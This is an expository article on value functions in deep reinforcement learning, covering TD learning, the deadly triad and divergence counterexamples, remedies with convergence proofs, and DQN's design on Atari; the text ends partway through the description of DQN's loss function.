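# Neural value functions in deep reinforcement learning: DQN on Atari, AlphaGo, and the problem of instability

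## What a value function is and why games led to neural ones

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, without being told the correct action. The program, or agent, might play a video game for points or a board game to win. Most of its actions bring no immediate reward, so it needs to judge how promising a situation is before the outcome arrives. A value function does this by giving the expected total future reward from that situation. Deep reinforcement learning represents such functions with many-layered neural networks. It became famous through two DeepMind systems: the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and AlphaGo, which beat top professionals at Go. Both worked even though there was no theoretical guarantee that a neural value function would settle on sensible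 numbers, and researchers already knew of cases in which value estimates grow without limit.

### A game with three squares

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a game small enough to solve by hand. Three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, stand in a column with an exit at each end. The agent moves up or down one square at a time. Reaching the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and either exit ends the game. The state is the square the agent is on, and the action is the move it makes. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, such as "always go down".

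The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards to come after a discount for delay. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

One kind of value function, V(s), is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy. Another, Q(s,a), is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. With γ = 0.9 and the policy "always go down", V is 1 at square 3, 0.9 at square 2 and 0.81 at square 1. With γ = 0, only the last step into the exit has any value, so the values can't guide an agent further up. With γ = 1, both moves from square 2 are worth 1, because an agent that goes up can still come back down and collect the reward, so the values give it no reason to take the short route.

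The values of neighbouring states are tied together. The return from here is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, written s′, and the same must hold for the averages. This is the Bellman equation, shown first for a fixed policy and then for the best possible one:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Q\*(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′,a′)]

E stands for the average over chance, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. In the small game, going down from square 2 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while going up is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. An agent that has Q\* can therefore play perfectly without looking ahead, by always taking the action with the largest Q\* value.

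### Learning from outcomes and learning from estimates

An agent that does not know the rules of its game cannot compute these averages and has to estimate them from play. Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the Bellman equation into an update. After each move, the agent shifts its estimate for the state it has just left towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached:

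V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Q-learning applies the same idea to action values, and its target uses the best-looking action in the next state:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Suppose the agent has learned that going down from square 3 is worth 1, and all its other estimates are still 0. It moves down from square 2 to square 3 and receives no reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so with α = 0.5 the estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.45, and repeating the move raises it to 0.675. In Murphy's worked example, each update sets the estimate equal to its target, and values spread back one square per game. Square 3 gets its value in the first game, square 2 in the second and square 1 in the third.

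Bootstrapping means training an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate. A Monte Carlo target instead uses only the return actually observed at the end. Sutton and Barto (2018) compare the two in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, using the example of a drive home from work. The driver leaves the highway expecting to need 15 more minutes, but gets stuck behind a slow truck, and the rest of the journey takes 23. A Monte Carlo learner with a step size of one half raises the 15-minute estimate by four minutes, but only after the driver reaches home. A temporal-difference (TD) learner, which bootstraps, can update the estimate during the drive. Ten minutes after leaving the highway, the driver expects to need another ten, so the target is 20 minutes and the same step size raises the estimate by two and a half minutes.

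The two targets can also lead to different estimates from the same data. Another of Sutton and Barto's examples has eight short episodes. One starts in state A, passes to state B and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Both methods value B at three quarters. For A, Monte Carlo learning gives 0, the only return seen from there. TD learning, run over the same episodes until its estimates settle, gives three quarters, because A always led to B. The Monte Carlo estimate for A fits the data perfectly, but the TD estimate should predict new episodes better, provided that the future depends only on the current state. However, TD's estimate for A is only as good as its estimate for B, because an error in one state's value passes to the states that lead there. This cannot happen with Monte Carlo targets when the values are stored in a table.

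Bootstrapping does not determine which policy the values describe. An agent has to try moves that look inferior to find out whether some are better, so it commonly takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one now and then. Suppose the agent goes down from square 1 to square 2 and then, as an experiment, back up. An on-policy method, such as Sarsa, learns about the policy the agent is actually following, including its experiments. Sarsa's target uses the value of the action actually taken, which here gives 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66. Q-learning uses the value of the best action instead, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It is an off-policy method, meaning that it learns about one policy from data that another produced. This is a large practical advantage because the data can come from anywhere, including older versions of the agent or the logs of a different system. Murphy notes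 that Q-learning provably reaches the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. That result assumes a table with a separate entry for each pair of state and action.

### Too many states for a table

Atari games and Go have too many states for a table that stores a value for each one. An Atari frame has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, according to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the first paper on DQN. That allows 128 to the power of 33,600 different pictures, a number with more than 70,000 digits. A game shows only a tiny fraction of them, but a single frame often leaves the situation unclear (a still picture of a ball does not show which way it is flying), so Mnih and colleagues treat the whole sequence of screens and actions so far as the state. A Go board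 has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which makes about 10¹⁷² arrangements, though the rules forbid some. With about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, there are around 10³⁶⁰ ways for a game to go. Storing the table would be a smaller problem than learning its values, because an entry improves only when the agent visits that exact state, and nearly every state it meets is new.

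The solution is to replace the table with a function approximator, a formula with adjustable parameters called weights. There are far fewer weights than states, so changing one weight changes the values of many states. In the small game, a single weight w can replace the table, with the estimated value of square n equal to w × n. Each update then changes w by the step size times the error times n, since n is the rate at which the estimate changes with w. Suppose w starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the agent always goes down. When it first steps from square 3 into the exit, it receives 1, so w rises to 0.3 and the three estimates become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The visit to square 3 has improved the estimates for all three squares. This effect is called generalisation, and it is the reason for using an approximator.

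Now the agent trains on a move from square 2 to square 3. The target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the estimate is 0.6, and the update raises w to 0.342. The estimate for square 2 rises to 0.684, as intended, but the estimate for square 3 also rises, to 1.026, which is more than the highest possible return in the game. The target for square 2 depends on the estimate for square 3, so it has risen to 0.923, and the estimate for square 2 is now further from its target than before the update. Another visit to square 3 would lower w again. If the training data seldom include that visit, as can happen when they come from a different policy, little stops the estimates from continuing to raise each other. Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad.

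Approximators are broadly either linear or nonlinear. In a linear one, the value is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the number of pieces on each part of a board. These features determine in advance which states' estimates will change together. If each feature is a circle drawn on a map of the states, training on one state changes the estimate for every state that shares a circle with it, and changes it most for those that share the most circles. A neural network is nonlinear. It passes weighted sums through nonlinear functions, layer after layer, and in effect builds its own features, so which estimates change together can shift during training. This makes it harder to analyse, but a linear function can be too crude. In backgammon, holding a certain point on the board is an asset early in the game and a liability late in it. A linear function of the raw board has to give that point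 the same value throughout, unless a person designs a feature for the exception.

### The backgammon exception

Backgammon was also where a neural value function first succeeded on a large scale. Gerald Tesauro of IBM tested TD learning on the game, which has more than 10²⁰ states, in the early 1990s and first reported the work in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992). *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the resulting program, TD-Gammon, whose network took in a board position and estimated the result of the game. The program played both sides, scored every position it could reach with the dice roll, and moved to the best one. After each move, the training rule shifted the previous estimate towards the new one and applied a shrinking share of the correction to earlier positions. Only the last update of a game used the real result.

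TD-Gammon's weights started out random, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units (the units between input and output), given only the raw board, played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using handmade features. Adding those features to the self-taught network made it stronger. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against world-class players, and version 2.1, which also looked two moves ahead, lost one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. These samples are small, and the dice add luck to the results. Sutton and Barto also report a later analysis of individual decisions, in which version 3.1 had a lopsided advantage over top humans in moving the pieces.

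The network's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which is often more than the difference between a master's move and a mediocre one. Tesauro's explanation is that the candidate positions in any one decision are similar, so the network's errors are about the same for all of them. It therefore still ranks them correctly, which is enough to choose the right move.

Attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers did less well, and Mnih and colleagues recall a widespread belief that the method worked only in backgammon. Backgammon's dice gave some grounds for this belief, since they push self-play into varied positions and help to bring even random games to an end. They also make the function to be learned smoother, because a small change in position makes a small change in the chance of winning, whereas the true value of a chess position is a win, a loss or a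 draw. Tesauro adds that even a linear evaluation beats a typical human beginner at backgammon, which gave the network a good base to build on. He doubts that the same holds for chess or Go, where a piece's worth depends more on the pieces around it.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested the suspicion by removing TD learning. They copied a similar network, added random noise to the copy's weights, played it against the original, and shifted the original's weights slightly towards the copy's whenever the copy won clearly. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good public program. That is far below TD-Gammon's standard, so the experiment does not show that TD learning is unnecessary, but it does suggest that backgammon is unusually well suited to programs that teach themselves. Meanwhile,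 theorists had shown that Q-learning with a nonlinear approximator could diverge, and most researchers turned to linear ones. Plaat (2020) writes in *Learning to Play* that before 2013, game programmers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful.

### Three meanings of "generalisation"

Claims about neural value functions often use the word "generalisation", which covers three different abilities. One is giving good values to unvisited states of the same game. TD-Gammon must have had this ability, because it saw only a tiny fraction of backgammon's positions in training. In the three-square game, this means estimating square 1 sensibly after a visit to square 3.

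Another is to cope with an altered version of the game, such as one with a longer column or with the reward moved to the top exit. DQN's success on many games is not evidence of this ability, because DeepMind reset its weights to random values before each new game, as Sutton and Barto point out.

The last is to judge states that someone else has chosen. The rules stay the same, but an opponent, or another agent's recorded play, leads to positions that the learner's own policy would rarely reach. Self-play is weak here because it trains the learner mostly on positions its own policy produces. Pollack and Blair describe the recurring failure of early self-taught programs, which played the same kinds of games over and over and remained vulnerable to other programs and human experts in positions they had missed. Their values could be consistent with one another and with every self-play game,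 yet still be wrong in positions an outside opponent chose.

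## Proofs and counterexamples: when value learning converges and when it diverges

Most researchers moved from neural value functions to linear ones in the 1990s because of a handful of proofs and counterexamples. Value learning provably settles on the right values when they are stored in a table. With a linear approximator, it still settles if the data come from the policy whose values the agent is learning. If the data come from another policy, or if the approximator is nonlinear, the estimates can grow forever, even in tiny problems.

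### Why a table converges

Suppose first that the agent knows the rules of its game, so it can compute averages exactly. It fills a table V with guesses and then replaces every entry at once with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. This replacement is the Bellman operator, T:

(TV)(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Take two tables, V and U, that differ by at most 10 in any state, and apply T to both. The rewards are the same in both cases and cancel out. What remains in each state is γ times an average of the old differences, and that average can't exceed 10. With γ = 0.9, the new tables differ by at most 9, and after another round by at most 8.1. In general:

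max |TV − TU| ≤ γ max |V − U|

The Bellman operator T for a fixed policy is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest gap between any two value tables by at most a fixed factor below 1, here the discount factor γ. T leaves the true value function unchanged, so each round of applying T brings any other table closer to it. The version of T that uses the best next action is also a contraction, because the maxima of two lists can't differ by more than the largest gap between matching entries. Cutting the error to 1% of its starting size takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, but up to 459 at γ = 0.99.

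A learning agent sees single transitions instead of averages, so TD learning and Q-learning update one entry at a time, moving it a small step towards a noisy sample of T. The proofs require the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that an estimate can travel any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions.

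The convergence argument can still hold when states share values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for a table in which each entry covers a group of states. In their Tetris example, they described the screen only by the height of the wall (0 to 20) and the number of holes in it (0 to 200), so 4,221 entries represented a vast number of walls. Each entry moves towards an average of the targets for its group. An average is never more extreme than its most extreme member, so the update is still a contraction, however often each state in the group appears in the data. The final error is at most e/(1 − γ), where e is the largest difference between the true values of two states in the same group.

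### The theorem for linear features

Unlike grouping, a weighted sum of features can extrapolate. Raising one state's estimate by 1 might raise another's by 2, which can break the contraction. Applying T usually produces a table that the features cannot represent, so the agent replaces it with the closest one they can. This step is called a projection. Which table is closest depends on how much an error in each state counts, and that choice determines whether learning is stable.

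Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied an agent that follows one fixed policy forever and learns from each state as it comes. In this case an error in state s counts in proportion to d(s), the fraction of time the policy spends there. The size of a table X is then:

‖X‖² = Σ d(s) X(s)²

Projection never increases a distance in this measure, just as a stick's shadow on flat ground is never longer than the stick when the sun is directly overhead. It remains to check T. If two tables differ by X, then after T they differ in state s by γ times the average of X over the next states. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so:

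Σ d(s) (E[X(s′) | s])² ≤ Σ d(s) E[X(s′)² | s] = Σ d(s′) X(s′)²

The equality on the right holds because d gives the long-run frequencies, so if the current state follows d, the next one does too. Applying T and then projecting therefore shrinks distances by at least a factor of γ. The equality can fail with any other frequencies, and it is the only step in the argument that needs on-policy data.

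The theorem has three main conditions. The policy must be able to get from every state to every other and settle into steady frequencies, no feature may be a combination of the others, and the step sizes must shrink as above. The weights then converge with probability 1, and the final estimates V_TD obey a bound:

‖V_TD − V_true‖ ≤ [(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)] × ‖V_best − V_true‖

V_best is the closest the features can come to the true values. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each correction reaches earlier states, as in TD-Gammon's training rule. At λ = 1, learning amounts to using Monte Carlo targets, and the factor is 1. At λ = 0, which is one-step TD learning, the factor is 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the bound allows a final error up to 100 times the best achievable error. If the features can express the true values exactly, both errors are zero.

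To derive the one-step bound, note that applying T and then projecting maps V_TD to itself and V_true to V_best. V_TD and V_best are therefore at most γ times as far apart as V_TD and V_true. If D is the final error and B is the smallest achievable error, then D ≤ γD + B, so D ≤ B/(1 − γ). Tsitsiklis and Van Roy add in a footnote that V. Papavassiliou had found a tighter bound. The two parts of the error are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives D² ≤ γ²D² + B², and the factor becomes 1/√(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 this is about 7, compared with 100 for the first bound. Some loss of accuracy does occur, though. Bertsekas, in *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*, constructed a simple problem in which the estimates get steadily worse as λ falls from 1 to 0.

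The theorem also applies only to the values of one fixed policy, whereas an agent that acts on its own estimates changes its policy as it learns. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out that their proof does not extend to this case unless the policy eventually settles, and that in some examples the policy never settles. *The divergence of reinforcement learning algorithms with value iteration and function approximation* presents a simple artificial problem on which TD(λ), Sarsa(λ) and several related methods diverge while the agent always takes the action it estimates to be best.

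### How two states can diverge

An example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1996 paper most clearly shows the danger of training on data from the wrong states. State 1 always leads to state 2, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The approximator has one weight, w. It gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w, so w = 0 is exactly right.

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, consider what happens when the agent trains only on state 1. The target is γ × 2w and the estimate is w, so an update with step size α changes w by:

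α(2γw − w) = α(2γ − 1)w

For γ above one half, this pushes w away from zero, whether w is positive or negative. Suppose γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and w = 1. The target is 1.98, so the error is 0.98 and w rises to 1.098. The estimate for state 1 has risen by 0.098, but the target has risen by almost twice as much, to 2.174, so the error has grown to 1.076. Every update multiplies w by 1.098. After 10 updates w is about 2.5, and after 50 it is about 107. A smaller step size slows the growth but does not stop it.

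Training on state 2 as well would help. Suppose state 2 leads back to itself. Its target is 2γw and its estimate is 2w, so an update there changes w by −4α(1 − γ)w, which is always towards zero. But at γ = 0.99, this moves w by only 0.04αw, while an update at state 1 moves it away from zero by 0.98αw, so it takes 25 updates at state 2 to undo one at state 1. An agent that follows the process makes enough updates at state 2, because it stays there once it arrives. If the agent instead trains on both states equally often, each pair of updates changes w by approximately α(6γ − 5)w, and w diverges whenever γ is above 5/6.

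The weight w can diverge even without small, noisy steps. In their original version, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy applied the Bellman operator exactly to both states and then chose the w that best fitted the results by least squares. Each round multiplied w by 6γ/5, which is greater than 1 under the same condition. Their 1997 paper generalises the result by showing that, for any fixed frequencies of training states chosen without regard to how the process moves, one can construct a process and a linear approximator for which one-step TD learning diverges.

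Van Hasselt and colleagues also show that a small change to the example can prevent divergence. They add a second learnable parameter, u, which starts at zero, so that the values become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). Training on both states equally often still makes the values climb steeply at first, but they then fall and converge to zero.

This happens because u changes the ratio between the two values. At first, state 2's value is twice state 1's, and the target for state 1 is far above its estimate. That error raises both w and u. As u grows, the values become more nearly equal, which weakens the upward push from state 1 and strengthens the downward one from state 2. At γ = 0.99, the two errors cancel when u reaches 48 and the ratio of the values is 49 to 50. By then w is already shrinking, because it affects state 2's value slightly more than state 1's. For very small steps starting from w =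 1, the values peak above 2,000 before they fall. A run stopped near the peak would look like divergence. The example suggests that a network with many weights might recover where a single weight cannot, but it doesn't prove that any network will.

### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

Leemon Baird's counterexample, published in 1995, shows that value learning can diverge even when the approximator is more flexible than the one in the two-state example, where one weight has to serve both states. The version that Sutton and Barto present has seven states and eight weights, so the approximator could match any table of values exactly. All rewards are zero and γ is 0.99.

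Six "upper" states each have the value 2wᵢ + w₈, where only that state uses the weight wᵢ and all seven states share w₈. The seventh state has the value w₇ + 2w₈. The policy being evaluated always moves to the seventh state and stays there. The policy that collects the data usually jumps to a random upper state, so the data contain all seven states equally often.

Sutton and Barto start with w₇ at 10 and every other weight at 1, which gives each upper state a value of 3 and the seventh a value of 12. The target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, so each upper state has an error of 8.88, while the seventh has an error of only −0.12. When all seven states are updated at once, the six upper errors all increase w₈, which counts twice in the seventh state's value. For each unit of upper-state error, before scaling by the step size, the upper updates raise each upper value by 10 and the seventh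 value by 12. These updates therefore raise the target faster than the upper values. The seventh state's update lowers the target, but by far too little to offset this, and the weights diverge for any positive step size.

Divergence is easy to fix in this case because the approximator can match any table. If we fit the targets completely at every round instead of taking a small step towards them, the calculation becomes the tabular one and converges. The same fix fails in the two-state example because no single w can fit both targets. Changing the data produces convergence in both cases.

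Both examples combine the three parts of the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training. Sutton and Barto define off-policy training as training on a distribution of transitions that differs from the one the target policy would produce. Sweeping evenly through all the states counts as off-policy training, even if the agent knows the rules perfectly and collects no data. In the least-squares calculation, the weights diverged without exploration, random outcomes or a changing policy, so the instability does not depend on any of these.

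The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* distinguish between two problems with off-policy data. The first concerns the targets, since the recorded actions may differ from those the target policy would take. Researchers can correct for this, for example by giving more weight to actions that the target policy is more likely to take. The second concerns which states the agent updates, and how often. In the two-state example, the agent has no actions to choose between, so every target is computed for the right policy. The estimates diverge only because the updates are not distributed across states as they would be under the target policy.

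An agent could avoid the triad by giving up any one of its parts, but each is useful. Large problems require function approximation. Monte Carlo targets remove bootstrapping, but Sutton and Barto report that some bootstrapping often makes learning much faster. Without it, the agent also has to store each episode until the outcome is known. An on-policy method such as Sarsa can often replace Q-learning, but it cannot learn about many policies from one stream of experience. Sutton and Barto also note that the danger may be smaller in practice than the counterexamples suggest. To their knowledge, nobody had seen Q-learning diverge when the agent mostly took the actions it rated highest and only occasionally explored, although there was no proof that it couldn't.

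### A spiral that diverges with on-policy data

The slides' rule for the triad, "Any two are OK, but not all three", holds for linear approximators but not in general. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 paper gives an example in which an agent with a nonlinear approximator and bootstrapping learns strictly on-policy, yet its estimates diverge.

The process has three states, which it visits equally often, and no rewards, so the correct value of every state is zero. The three value estimates are the coordinates of a point. As the approximator's single parameter, θ, increases, this point spirals outwards around the origin in a plane. A low enough θ would therefore bring all three estimates arbitrarily close to zero.

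On this plane, the Bellman operator moves a point closer to the origin but also rotates it part of the way around. The new point is a better set of values, as the contraction argument requires, but it is not on the spiral. The nearest point on the spiral is further round in the direction of the rotation, where the arm is further from the origin. The closest approximation to the improved values is therefore worse than the values the agent started with, and the next update moves them further out again.

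TD learning takes small steps in θ instead of jumping to the nearest point, but it drifts in the same direction. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show this by analysing the average motion of θ for very small steps, and find that both θ and the values go to infinity. The approximator is smooth in θ, so requiring smoothness would not exclude the example. They call the example "somewhat contrived", though, and leave open whether a neural network could behave the same way.

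Off-policy data and nonlinearity are therefore separate hazards. With off-policy data, the wrong states get the updates, and this can make even a linear approximator diverge. With a nonlinear approximator, the set of tables it can express is curved, and the projection argument fails even when every state gets its proper share of updates. For one-step TD learning of a fixed policy's values, the results are:

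| Approximator | On-policy data | Off-policy data |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Converges to the true values | Converges if training keeps covering every state |
| Linear | Converges, with a bounded error | Can diverge (two-state example, Baird's counterexample) |
| Nonlinear | Can diverge (spiral) | Can diverge |

A remedy for one hazard need not work for the other, since collecting on-policy data would stop the growth in the two-state example but would not help with the spiral. Both hazards apply to DQN because it learns off-policy and uses a neural network.

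### Why TD learning is not gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The designer chooses a measure of error, and each update moves the weights in the direction that reduces it fastest. If the steps are small enough, the error decreases on average. Monte Carlo value learning has this guarantee because the observed return does not depend on the weights, which makes the squared difference between estimate and return a fixed objective. The guarantee holds even with nonlinear approximators and off-policy data.

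TD learning looks similar, but its target contains the weights. Write δ for the TD error, which is the target minus the estimate, and ∇V(s) for the rates at which the estimate changes with each weight. The update is:

w ← w + αδ∇V(s), where δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The update treats its target as a constant. As Tsitsiklis and Van Roy explain, each step goes downhill on the squared distance to the current target, but the target moves, so the error function changes with every step.

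In general, temporal-difference updates are not gradient descent on any fixed objective, as a table with two entries shows. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 with no reward, and state 2 leads to the end with reward r. Leaving out the step size, the updates are γV₂ − V₁ for the first entry and r − V₂ for the second. If both were downhill steps on one smooth function, the derivative of the first update with respect to V₂ would equal the derivative of the second update with respect to V₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. These derivatives are γ and zero, respectively.

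This table converges anyway, so lacking an objective does not by itself cause divergence. It only removes the usual reason to expect convergence, which must then come from the contraction. With a single weight, the updates always descend some function, but that function may be useless as a measure of error. When the agent trains only on state 1 in the two-state example, the function is −(γ − ½)w². For γ above one half, it has no minimum, and the updates move w further from zero without limit.

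### Remedies with proofs

Baird's own solution, the residual-gradient method, is to turn TD learning into real gradient descent. It takes the squared TD error as the objective and differentiates the target along with the estimate:

w ← w + αδ(∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′))

In the two-state example, training only on state 1 now changes w by −α(2γ − 1)²w. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 0.904, so w falls from 1 to about 0.006 after 50 updates, whereas ordinary TD learning raises it to 107. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the guarantee of convergence to a local minimum covers both hazards, nonlinear approximators and off-policy data, under mild conditions. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* extended the approach to more methods, including Q-learning and Sarsa, whose original forms fail to converge on some simple problems.

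The residual-gradient method can converge to the wrong values. Sutton and Barto give an example with a full table and γ = 1. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability. B always ends with a reward of 1 and C with a reward of 0. The true values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and ordinary TD learning finds them. With these values, the first step of each episode has a TD error of +½ or −½ and the second has none, so the mean squared error is ⅛. Lowering B to ¾ and raising C to ¼ makes both errors ¼ in size and reduces the mean squared error to 1/16. The residual-gradient method minimizes this error, so it converges to these values instead of the true ones.

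Kang (2026) gives the general reason in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. The average squared TD error in a state is the square of the average error plus the variance of the target. The first term measures whether the estimate is right, but the second adds a penalty for chance in the game, which the agent can reduce by estimating values for good and bad outcomes that are closer together than the true values. The agent can remove the variance by drawing two independent next states from the same starting point, which a simulator may allow but ordinary experience does not.

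This correction can still fail when different states have the same features. Suppose A is really two states with identical features, one that always leads to B and one that always leads to C. Nothing is random after the start, so a second sample is the same as the first, and the method again gives ¾ and ¼. Sutton and Barto conclude that the Bellman error, meaning the average TD error in each state, is the wrong thing to minimise. They show that an agent with access only to features cannot determine the Bellman error even from unlimited data. They also report that the method learns much more slowly than ordinary TD learning. Baird had proposed mixing the two updates to recover some of the speed.

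Gradient-TD methods, which Sutton and several colleagues developed from the late 2000s, use a different objective. They ignore any part of the Bellman error that the features cannot express and minimise the rest, the projected Bellman error. With linear features, this is zero at exactly the point where ordinary TD learning would settle if it were stable. One version keeps a second set of weights, h, alongside w. With φ and φ′ standing for the features of the current and next states, its updates are:

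h ← h + β(δ − h·φ)φ

w ← w + α(φ − γφ′)(h·φ)

The weights h learn to predict the average TD error from the features, and β is their step size. Using this prediction in place of the latest error removes the need for a second sample. In the example with A, B and C, the errors of +½ and −½ at A average to zero, so the prediction there is zero and the updates don't move B and C away from their true values. If the data come from another policy, each update also needs a correction factor for the difference in how often the two policies choose the action. With linear features and suitable step sizes, the method provably converges off-policy, and the computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

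Hamid Maei, Sutton and others extended this to smooth nonlinear approximators in 2009. The set of tables such an approximator can express is curved, so it has no single projection. Their method instead projects onto the flat surface that touches the set at the current weights, and adds a term to the update to account for the curvature. The weights provably converge to a point where the slope of the objective is zero, so the method cannot diverge on the spiral. The guarantee is weaker than in the linear case. The final point may be only a local minimum, and the theorem doesn't limit how far its values are from the true ones.

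Van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in 2018 that the proposed solutions to divergence "have not been widely adopted in practice" and mostly do not extend to nonlinear approximators. Gradient-TD needs a second learner with its own step size to tune, and it can learn slowly even when it is stable. Sutton and Barto ran one version on Baird's counterexample and found that the projected error fell to almost zero, but the values were still far from correct after 1,000 sweeps. Ordinary TD updates with neural networks had already worked in backgammon and then on Atari, so practitioners had little reason to accept slower learning in return for a proof of convergence.

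Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings among the field's practical weaknesses. DQN's designers kept the ordinary Q-learning update but changed the data and targets fed into it. For example, they added a target network, an older copy of the network, to compute the targets. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that this slows the divergence in the two-state example but does not stop it.

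## The Atari demonstration: how DQN worked and what it scored

DQN combined all three parts of the deadly triad. DeepMind first tried it on seven Atari games. In their 2013 workshop paper, Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each game for 10 million frames. DQN beat all earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong.

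No theorem ruled out divergence, so the researchers watched for it. Before training, they collected a fixed set of screens from random play. During training, they tracked the network's highest action value for each screen, averaged over the set. This average rose smoothly while the game scores jumped up and down, and no run diverged. The smooth rise doesn't show that the values were accurate, though, because estimates can climb steadily past the true values.

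The better-known version of DQN appeared in *Nature* in 2015, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. They raised the number of games to 49 and trained five times as long on each. They kept the replay memory and reward clipping from 2013, but enlarged the network, limited the size of the errors it learned from, and added the target network. In 2013, the learning network had computed its own targets.

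A smaller change removed the last setting that differed between games. The 2013 agent saw every fourth frame in most games, but it needed every third frame in Space Invaders because the blinking lasers were invisible at the usual rate. In 2015 the researchers merged each frame with the one before it, which made blinking objects visible, and used every fourth frame in all games.

### From the screen to an action

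An Atari console draws 60 frames a second. DQN chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second. For each of those fourth frames, a preprocessing step takes the higher value of each pixel in that frame and the previous one, keeps only the brightness, and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels. The network receives the last four of these pictures as a stack, which spans about a fifth of a second, enough to show which way a ball is moving.

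The first three layers of the network are convolutional. Each consists of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture and compute a weighted sum at every stop. A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so it can detect the same pattern in any part of the screen. Each hidden layer then replaces negative sums with zero. The 2015 design has these sizes:

| Layer | Computation | Output | Weights |
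|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Four stacked pictures | 84 × 84 × 4 | none |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moving 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,224 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 at a time | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,832 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 512 units, each using the whole previous layer | 512 | 1,606,144 |
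| Output | One value per action | 4 to 18 | up to 9,234 |

The network has about 1.7 million weights, roughly two and a half times as many as the 2013 version. About 95% of them are in the layer of 512 units.

Some earlier networks took the action as an input, so they had to run once for every possible action. DQN's network takes only the screens and has one output per action, so a single run gives all the Q values. The agent explores by taking a random action with probability ε (epsilon). During training, ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stays there. During testing, it is 0.05.

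### One transition through the loss function

After each decision, the agent stores a transition in its replay memory. The transition consists of the stack of pictures before the action, the action, the reward, the stack after the action, and whether the episode ended. The memory holds the latest million transitions, or about 18.5 hours of play.

*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) describes a reproduction of DQN, including details that the *Nature* paper covered only briefly or left out. The agent first takes 50,000 random steps to put varied experience in the memory. It then updates the network once every four decisions, using a minibatch of 32 randomly chosen transitions. On average, it therefore uses each transition about eight times before discarding it.

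Each update is a step downhill on this loss function:

L(w) = E[(r + γ max Q(s′,a′; w⁻) − Q(s,a; w))²]

Here w is the network's current weights and w⁻ is the target network's weights. The average is over transitions from the memory, and γ is 0.99. If the game ends or the player loses a life in the transition, the target is the reward alone.

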